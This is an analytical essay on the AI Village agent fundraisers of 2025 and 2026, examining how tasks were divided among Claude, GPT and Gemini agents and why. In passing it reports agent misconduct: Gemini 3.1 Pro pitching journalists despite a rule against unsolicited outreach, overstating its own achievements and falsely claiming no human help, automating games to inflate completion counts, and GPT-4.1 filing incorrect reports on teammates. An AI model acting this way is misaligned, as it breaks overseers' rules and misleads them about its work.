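Chat moderation gave the organisers some control over the viewers' influence. Tekofsky says they introduced it earlier than planned, and mentions it straight after the OnlyFans page. In *Season recap of the village* she calls it "auto-moderation", so software probably did the screening, but she doesn't explain what it blocked. Viewers evidently still had plenty of room to distract the agents, since Gemini, which only joined on 24 April, ended up tutoring somebody in maths.

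### Designing the village for an audience

The organisers' choice of tools shaped the work more than most of their chat messages did. A LessWrong commenter on *Season recap of the village* suggested giving the agents a text-based browser, which shows web pages without graphics. The organisers replied that it would struggle with websites that rely heavily on JavaScript and would make it harder for viewers to follow what the agents were doing.

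This was a reasonable choice for a public demonstration, but the agents lost much of their fundraising time to buttons, forms and pop-up windows. It's hard to say how much time a text-based browser would have saved, because Gmail might have worked badly in it and o1 would still have been suspended from Reddit.

Another commenter, who had experience pitching to policymakers, questioned whether the demonstration was worth making. The commenter argued that other projects had already shown these capabilities and that policymakers would struggle to connect harmless-looking agents with the risks of AI. The commenter thought more meetings and cold emails would do more good than another experiment.

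The organisers answered that they were presenting current capabilities in an accessible form and did not see the village mainly as new research. They wanted people to form their own view of AI and were not trying to make the most persuasive case for AI safety. For the same reason, they ran one village that everyone could watch and talk to instead of repeating the experiment many times. The viewers' interference was therefore part of the design. Because there was only one village, there was no second fundraiser in April 2025 with the same agents and a closed chat, which would have shown how much the viewers changed the work.

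### Replacing an agent also reassigned its work

No account describes the organisers telling a new agent which job to take. But they changed the division of labour whenever they replaced an agent, because the old agent's tasks stopped unless someone else took them over, and the new agent had different habits.

The clearest example is the change from o1 to o3. On its last day of recorded work, o1 was looking for more local news outlets to contact. o3 mostly made images, and nobody is known to have continued o1's search. The change thus shifted effort from contacting news outlets to making images, though the agents had not decided that they needed images more.

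Replacing agents also took work away from those that kept failing at it, which the agents are not known to have done to each other. o1 had spent days on one email, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was stuck formatting a press release. Both jobs ended when the organisers removed the agents.

The organisers replaced agents as new models were released, rather than simply removing the worst performer. GPT-4o, which they considered the weakest, was the first to go. But they also removed Claude 3.5 Sonnet while keeping GPT-4.1 to the end of the campaign, even though it was "actively unhelpful".

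It was just as important that the organisers never replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is partly why it kept its role for so long. It held the Twitter account, and a successor would have had to take over that login or start again with no followers.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet seems to have had notice that it was leaving, since AI Digest lists its last three donation checks under titles that include the words "before transition". Shortly before these checks, it ran a session called "Share JustGiving URLs", which may have been meant to help its teammates. It could have used its remaining time to brief them on its unfinished work.

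### What the viewers' donations mean for the agents' outreach

AI Digest doesn't explain how it knows that viewers were the main source of donations in 2025. The organisers hadn't asked donors why they gave, but they could have recognised some donors from the chat.

If "main source" means more than half, people who were not already watching gave less than $992. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's tweets, the EA Forum posts and the press release could have directly raised only part of that. They may have raised more indirectly by bringing people to the stream, but nobody tracked how viewers found it. *Last Chance to Make a Difference!* counted only 26 supporters, who gave about $76 each on average, so one generous viewer could have given more than weeks of tweeting raised.

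Viewers may also have donated because they saw the agents struggle. Binksmith told Cognitive Revolution that it was endearing to watch an intelligent-seeming agent struggle towards a goal, and that people naturally wanted to help. The EA Forum critic wondered how much of the money came from pity. If some of it did, GPT-4o's mistakes, such as opening a drawing program when it meant to check its email, may have helped to raise money. This is speculation, but it is hard to rule out because the donors had been watching all four agents.

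A LessWrong reader asked how much of the money depended on donors finding the bots funny, and how much anonymous humans could have raised with the same campaign. The organisers replied under *Season recap of the village* that they had no prediction. They pointed out that websites had suspended the agents for being bots and that some people dislike bots. Agents posing as humans might have got past more bot checks and written more sympathetic appeals, but anonymous humans might have raised less because they would have been less remarkable.

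Because viewers took part in the donations, it is difficult to rank the agents by the money they brought in. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the most outreach and set up the first donation page, without which viewers could not have given as they did. This is good evidence that it did the most useful work, but we can't tell from it how much less the campaign would have raised if Claude had set up the page and never tweeted.

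## Did the split come from the models or from the circumstances?

Claude 3.7 Sonnet probably got its main jobs because it could finish website tasks that its teammates could not, and kept them because it held the logins. The evidence is a handful of tasks in one campaign. In April 2026 the organisers gave newer agents the same goal under different rules, and several of the jobs went to agents from other model families.

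### Why did Claude 3.7 Sonnet do most of the effective work?

There are at least four possible explanations, and each predicts something different about the 2025 record:

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Skill at operating web pages | Claude 3.7 Sonnet finishes tasks that teammates with the same access fail at |
| Ownership of the accounts | An agent keeps the work that needs its login, and roles change when the accounts change |
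| Platforms' bans on bots | An agent assigned to a hostile site fails there, whichever model it runs |
| Arrival and length of stay | Agents that start early and stay long get more done |

The press release is the fairest test of skill, because every agent had its own Gmail account and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's Twitter login gave it no advantage in sending email. Claude and o1 had also both been in the fundraiser since the first day. Claude sent out a release, while o1 spent six days struggling with attachments and subject lines.

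The two Claudes came from the same developer, started together and attempted many of the same tasks, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to open a donation page and got stuck on its press release. Claude 3.7 Sonnet seems to have been better at finishing tasks, though the donation page is weaker evidence of this than the press release, because the two may not have faced the same robot check. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wasn't faster. AI Digest counts 120 computer actions an hour for it over its whole stay, fewer than for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (149), o3 (130) or Gemini 2.5 Pro (176). Tekofsky, describing the agents five months into the project, called Claude 3.7 Sonnet "definitely the slowest" and also "always on task".

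A later contest removed some of the advantages that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had in the fundraiser. From 26 June 2025 each agent ran its own merchandise store, so no agent depended on a teammate's login. Claude Opus 4 won with a profit of $126, while its competitors made about $40, according to Tekofsky. It had joined the Village only five weeks before the contest, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet twelve weeks before. AI Digest reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made eight sales and that Gemini 2.5 Pro never managed to list a product. In that contest, the model therefore mattered more than how long it had been in the Village, although selling T-shirts is a different job from raising money for charity.

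Account ownership can't explain how Claude 3.7 Sonnet came to run Twitter, because none of the agents had an account when the campaign began. It better explains why Claude kept the job. When the agents started organising a story event after the fundraiser, they needed new accounts, and the work spread to other agents. On 19 May, ten days after the campaign closed, GPT-4.1 opened a session to post an invitation on Twitter. Its notes of 21 May, published by AI Digest, list setting up Twitter and Instagram accounts as o3's job. These notes and session titles don't prove that either agent did the work well, but they suggest that models other than Claude would also take on tweeting.

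Bans explain some of the other agents' failures better than they explain Claude's success. Reddit eventually blocked every agent known to have tried it. If the agents had given Reddit to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Twitter to o1, Claude might have achieved much less. Claude was also lucky to keep its campaign account on Twitter. According to AI Digest, Twitter suspended Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 after the agent accidentally tweeted its own password while asking for technical support.

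Arrival time helps explain why o3, GPT-4.1 and Gemini took supporting jobs, since other agents already ran the main accounts. It doesn't explain the split among the original four, who all had the same first two weeks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had taken on its main jobs by 14 April, before the organisers replaced any agent, and its longer stay mostly gave it more time to tweet.

### The 2026 campaign

For the village's first anniversary, the organisers again asked agents to choose a charity together and raise as much money as they could. The agents chose Doctors Without Borders (MSF). According to AI Digest, the aim was to run the latest models for a similar number of hours and see how they did with full autonomy.

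| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Up to four at a time | Four at first, six by the end |
| Viewers could write in the chat | Yes | No |
| Unsolicited outreach to people | Allowed | Required approval |
| Main audience for promotion | People | Other AI agents |
| Total raised | $1,984 | $510 |
| Donors or supporters | 26 | 17 |
| Average per donor | $76 | $30 |

The agents at first aimed far too low because they had the wrong total for 2025. On 10 April, Gemini 3.1 Pro announced on Dev.to, a blogging site for programmers, that the campaign had raised $235 from six supporters, had beaten the previous year's $232 and now had a stretch goal of $250 (gemini-3-1-pro, 2026, *FINAL COUNTDOWN*). The campaign continued past that day's deadline and had raised $300 when Binksmith corrected the 2025 figure four days later.

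The outreach rule also changed the agents' work. *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village* (gemini-3-1-pro, 2026) describes a strict rule against unsolicited outreach to humans. On 14 April Binksmith introduced a tool for requesting approval, but a bug lost all of that day's requests, according to AI Digest. Tekofsky fixed it the next day and urged the agents to do something more creative than post links. The agents had just spent a week interacting with AI agents outside the village, and they directed most of their promotion at those agents, who had no money to give.

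AI Digest attributes the fall from $1,984 to $510 mainly to reduced human interest, partly because viewers could no longer talk to the agents. A fundraiser run by AI agents was also less of a novelty by then. This explanation is plausible, so the lower total is weak evidence about whether the 2026 agents divided their work better or worse.

### Who did what in 2026?

Claude Opus 4.6 made the donation page. AI Digest also credits "Opus" with a promotional video and with flooding ClawPrint, a small blogging site for AI agents. Opus had written 187,270 of the 187,460 comments there, or 99.9%. Claude Opus 4.7, which joined the village on 17 April, may have written some of those.

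GPT-5.4 ran the campaign's Twitter account and published videos on YouTube. It may have published the video that Opus made, but no account of the campaign confirms this. It also organised the donation data and, according to AI Digest's *GPT-5.4*, rechecked the donation links before every claim it made about them.

Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote on Dev.to, and tried and failed to post on LessWrong and Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. AI Digest's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* adds that the agent pitched the story to journalists until an organiser reminded it that unsolicited outreach was forbidden. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote more than 34 articles for ClawPrint and posted on outside forums.

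Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in *We are 5 AI Agents who built a 29-page Charity Website* that its teammates' screens had frozen while its own kept working, so it became the only agent that operated a web browser through the screen. The others could still write code and use typed commands. If so, a technical fault decided who did the browser work. But Gemini 3.1 Pro was describing its own importance, and AI Digest's profile warns that it tends to overstate what it has completed.

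The same post's claim that the agents had "collaborated entirely on our own" is false, because a human supporter called Minuteandone gave them regular feedback even though the chat was closed to viewers. According to AI Digest, GPT-5.4 assumed that it could not create a YouTube channel until Minuteandone told it that it could. Minuteandone also suggested building a game, reported cut-off links in the video descriptions and objected that the campaign's thank-you generator was misleading, because the thanks did not come from the agents. The agents made changes in response each time.

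AI Digest doesn't say where Minuteandone posted these comments. Agents could also ask for human help by writing to the village's help address or filling in a request form, according to AI Digest's *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*. Closing the chat therefore reduced human steering but didn't end it. A viewer's suggestion gave GPT-5.4 a new channel to run, which affected the division of labour more than most viewers' suggestions did in 2025.

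### Do model families keep distinctive habits?

The organisers, AI Digest, think the split came from the models. In their comparison of the two campaigns, they say that each model family and line behaves distinctively when pursuing real-world goals. They call Sonnet "The Marketing Genius" and the GPT models "The Sleepers & Social Media Washouts". They describe Gemini as going from tortured artist to conspiracy theorist, and find that Opus behaves roughly like Sonnet but produces far more.

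A habit is not the same as a role, so the claim could be true even if the jobs moved around. But if a family's habits determined the division of labour, similar jobs should have gone to the same family in both years. The results are mixed:

| Role | 2025 | 2026 | Same family? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating the donation page | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes |
| Running Twitter | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-5.4 | No |
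| Posting on the EA Forum | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, possibly others | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Partly |
| Contacting the press | o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 3.1 Pro | No |
| Making images or video | o3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | No |
| Checking donation records | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several GPT and o-series agents | GPT-5.4 | Partly |

The donation page was the only job that clearly stayed within one model family, and that could easily be chance. Two of the four agents named in Gemini's post of 10 April were Claudes, so a random choice among them would have given the page to a Claude half the time.

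In 2026, the Claude agents kept only part of the EA Forum role. Claude Sonnet 4.6 posted an appeal there that introduced the village and, unlike the 2025 closing appeal, made clear that AI agents were behind the campaign. Gemini 3.1 Pro also posted updates there, including one reporting $115 from three supporters.

In both years, a Gemini agent did something its teammates could not, but for different reasons. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro found a way to share an image, using a workaround that any of the agents could have tried. In 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro operated the browser because it apparently had the only working screen.

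The Twitter results are the hardest to explain with the organisers' labels. GPT-5.4 struggled to reach ten followers, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 177 after three weeks. Trouble clicking buttons is unlikely to be the reason, because GPT-5.4 was probably much better at using a computer than any agent in the 2025 campaign. OpenAI reports that it completed 75.0% of tasks on OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating a desktop computer from screenshots, compared with 72.4% for humans.

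GPT-5.4 could still have been worse at writing tweets, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's later experience suggests that followers had become harder to get. From July 2026 the organisers gave Gemini the goal of gaining Twitter followers. It reached about 145 before Twitter suspended the account, fewer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet had gained while also doing other work. No Claude agent ran the campaign's Twitter account in 2026, and no GPT agent kept one going in the 2025 fundraiser, so comparing the two campaigns can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the year.

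The evidence that Sonnet is a marketing genius is also thin. AI Digest's example from 2026 is a joke that Claude Sonnet 4.6 posted to other AI agents, who were unlikely to donate. Its work on a later goal looks more like mass production than a talent for reaching people. When the organisers asked it to improve animal wellbeing, it built a website of roughly 122,729 pages, according to AI Digest's *Claude Sonnet 4.6*. It said early on that it could not see whether anyone read them, and in August it found that Bing had indexed about 0.14% of the site.

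Mass production might be a habit of the Claude family, though Gemini agents do it too. AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.6* describes that agent as turning almost any goal into a high-volume pipeline. *Claude Opus 4.7*, also from AI Digest, reports that its subject wrote six ClawPrint essays for the fundraiser, then another admitting that donations had not moved in seven hours. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's many planning documents in 2025 fit the same pattern. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote more than 4,400 poems in the autumn of 2026, according to AI Digest, and Gemini 3.1 Pro automated simple games to claim thousands of completions.

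Pausing and looping also occurred in more than one model family. GPT-4o was the agent that kept pausing itself in 2025, but AI Digest reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro once miscalculated a pause and stopped for 24 hours, missing a launch day. GPT-4.1, both of the 2025 Claudes and Gemini 2.5 Pro all got caught in loops. AI Digest reports that the later GPT-5.4 had neither problem.

The best candidate for a lasting GPT habit is probably checking and record-keeping. GPT-4.1 made itself the auditor in 2025, o3 spent weeks on spreadsheets during later goals, and GPT-5.4 became what AI Digest calls the village's auditor. The quality of this work differed greatly. GPT-4.1 filed incorrect reports about its teammates, while GPT-5.4 was careful to claim only what it had confirmed. Claude Opus 4.7 showed the habit too, writing a long series of posts about verification and its own retractions.

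### Differences within a family

AI Digest's activity counts offer another test. If families had fixed ways of working in a team, agents from one developer should resemble each other more than they resemble agents from elsewhere. A chart on AI Digest's page about Claude 3.7 Sonnet covers 22 agents, including eight from OpenAI and ten from Anthropic:

| Developer | Net delegations per hour | Chat messages per hour |
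|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −0.3 (GPT-4.1) to +0.4 (o4-mini) | 5.2 (GPT-5) to 46.1 (GPT-4.1) |
| Anthropic | −0.2 (Claude Opus 4) to +0.1 (Claude Opus 4.5) | 12.2 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) to 26.2 (Claude Opus 4.1) |

The two developers' ranges overlap, and OpenAI's agents differ more from each other than a typical OpenAI agent differs from a typical Anthropic one. GPT-4.1 wrote about nine times as many messages an hour as GPT-5. So knowing that an agent is a GPT model doesn't help much in predicting whether it will direct others or how much it will talk. The Claudes are more alike, which gives the organisers' claim some support. But the agents had different goals and teammates, and both could change these rates.

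### Character from training or from experience

TIME (2026) describes the personality behind one Gemini agent's behaviour as emergent, meaning that its developer did not program it in directly. The behaviour could still come from training, from what happened in the village, or from both. In TIME's example, Gemini ran into what it took to be bugs during a tournament. The organisers suggested that it work around them, but it quit and appointed itself the village historian. A different model might have reacted differently, and Gemini might not have taken on that role if it hadn't run into the apparent bugs.

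In *The Persona-lities of the AI Village*, Tekofsky proposes two ways experience could give an agent a lasting character. An agent whose notes list 37 faulty buttons will probably blame the website for its next misclick too, and one correction from a human will do little to change that. Agents also prompt each other through the chat, so a discouraged or overconfident teammate can change how the rest behave.

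Either process could turn an early accident into a role. Claude 3.7 Sonnet opened a Twitter account on the first day, and a record of that in its notes would have prompted it to tweet on the second. A fresh copy of the same model that joined after o1 had opened the account might have done something else. Tekofsky acknowledges in her 2025 retrospective that the village runs only one copy of each model with one set of notes, so observers can't tell what is typical of the model from what comes from that copy's history.

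### What prevents a causal conclusion?

The comparison between the campaigns has too many differences to isolate the effect of the models:

- There was one fundraiser in each year, so a lucky login or a generous donor could have changed the result, with no repeat runs to average it out.
- The 2026 team had none of the seven models from 2025. The organisers retired Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 February 2026, about six weeks before the campaign. Gemini 2.5 Pro was still in the village, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's lists of the fundraising team leave it out.
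- The first fundraiser run by AI agents could only happen once, and the second had less novelty to attract donors.
- The organisers had closed the chat and restricted outreach by 2026. Either change could have lowered donations, and both pushed agents towards jobs that didn't involve talking to people.
- The agents influenced each other, so a strong model may have looked weak because of its teammates.
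- Most of the evidence about the 2026 roles comes from posts by the agents and summaries written by Claude models.

The organisers, AI Digest, compare the project to doing anthropology in a real village rather than running a controlled test. Tekofsky calls its results existence proofs, which show that a behaviour can happen but not how often or why. The fundraiser shows that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could run a Twitter campaign for five weeks, but only a comparison with other models in the same position could show whether it did so because it was Claude.

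Binksmith announced in June 2026 that the village's data was available on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, so researchers can study the existing runs in more detail. For example, they could check how often each agent in 2025 tried to open an account before Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded. They can't learn from the data what would have happened if another agent had held the Twitter login.

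A better test would repeat the 2025 fundraiser several times with fresh copies of the same models, giving the Twitter and JustGiving logins to a different agent each time. Skill would be the stronger explanation if Claude 3.7 Sonnet still did most of the outreach without the logins, while account ownership would be if most of the outreach was done by whichever agent had them. Retired agents brought back with their old notes, as the village sometimes does, would not be suitable because Claude 3.7 Sonnet's notes already describe it as the village's longest-serving agent.
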